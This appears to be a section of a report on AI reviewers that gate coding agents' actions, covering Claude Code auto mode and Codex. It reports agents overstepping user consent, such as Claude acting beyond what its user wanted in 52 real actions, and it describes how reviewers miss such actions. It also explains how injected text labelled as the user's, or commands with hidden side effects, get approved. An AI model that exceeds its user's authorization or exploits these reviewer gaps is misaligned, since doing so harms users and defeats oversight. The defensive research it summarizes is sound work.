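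The designers disagree about what the reviewer should read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Leaving out the prose prevents the agent from arguing the reviewer into a bad decision, and leaving out the tool results keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer directly. But the reviewer sometimes cannot determine whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up. According to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), the Codex reviewer also reads shortened tool results and can look things up. This access gives it more evidence but also gives an attacker more ways to reach it.

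Either way, the reviewer depends on the record to establish what the user wanted. If the harness has put a stranger's words in the user role, the reviewer treats them as the user's consent. In one of He and colleagues' cases, the Codex reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action", although the user had approved nothing. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defenses, auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction behind it came in the user's input. That may be right when the user wrote the instruction, but it leaves little protection when someone else's words are labeled as the user's.

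Anthropic anticipated the problem with sub-agents. Because a delegated task looks fully authorized from inside the sub-agent, auto mode reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return to the main agent. Even with auto mode on, He and colleagues reached all 13 objectives.

Even with correct labels and no attacker, the reviewer can misjudge what the user consented to. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had noticed the danger but misjudged whether the user's words authorized the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwrite the shared history of the code, and changing the labels would not settle what she meant.

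The miss rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently stress-tested auto mode, and *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing with a miss rate as high as 81%. In another case of incomplete coverage, 36.8% of actions in that testing never reached the reviewer, probably because auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review.

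Anthropic also reports an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the same models without it let through only 0.09% of attempts on average. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without automatic review. Review reduced that rate to 5.83%, a real improvement but far from a guarantee.

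Ordinary software can at least block an action when the model reviewing it returns a broken response. Li and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex CLI five kinds of broken response, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection, and both blocked the action every time. They did not try to mislead the reviewer, but OpenAI's own testers did and found cases in which it approved commands it should have stopped. Trębacz and colleagues are fixing those cases but do not expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

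### Approving a command without its effects

A careful person can also approve the wrong thing, because a command's text may not show what it does. *Approval Laundering* (Yang Wang, 2026) gives the example of a developer who approves a command that saves a version of her work. The project has a script that runs before each save and adds every changed file, including private notes she never meant to save. The agent runs exactly the command she approved, but in 9 of 20 test runs the notes were saved too.

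Wang built a token that ties an approval to one user, agent, session, tool and set of arguments. In his tests, it stopped a sub-agent from using its parent's approval and an approval from carrying over into a later session. It made no significant difference to the saved notes, because every item the token records was correct. Even approval of one exact call, which Dongol's analysis supports, is not enough when the call starts other programs. Wang tested only Claude Code, in projects he had set up to expose the problem, so the 9 in 20 doesn't indicate how often this happens in ordinary work. The fault doesn't depend on a language model, since a person who typed the command would get the same result.

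One remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the reviewer a short report of what changed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two requests that auto mode let through. In one, a deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. With the report, the reviewer blocked both, and the agent found a safe way to finish each task. The typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

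A trial run works best for file changes, which the sandbox can discard. It helps less with the private file from the earlier example. The report could show where the file was about to be sent, but the reviewer would still have to work out from the session's record whether the user wanted it sent.
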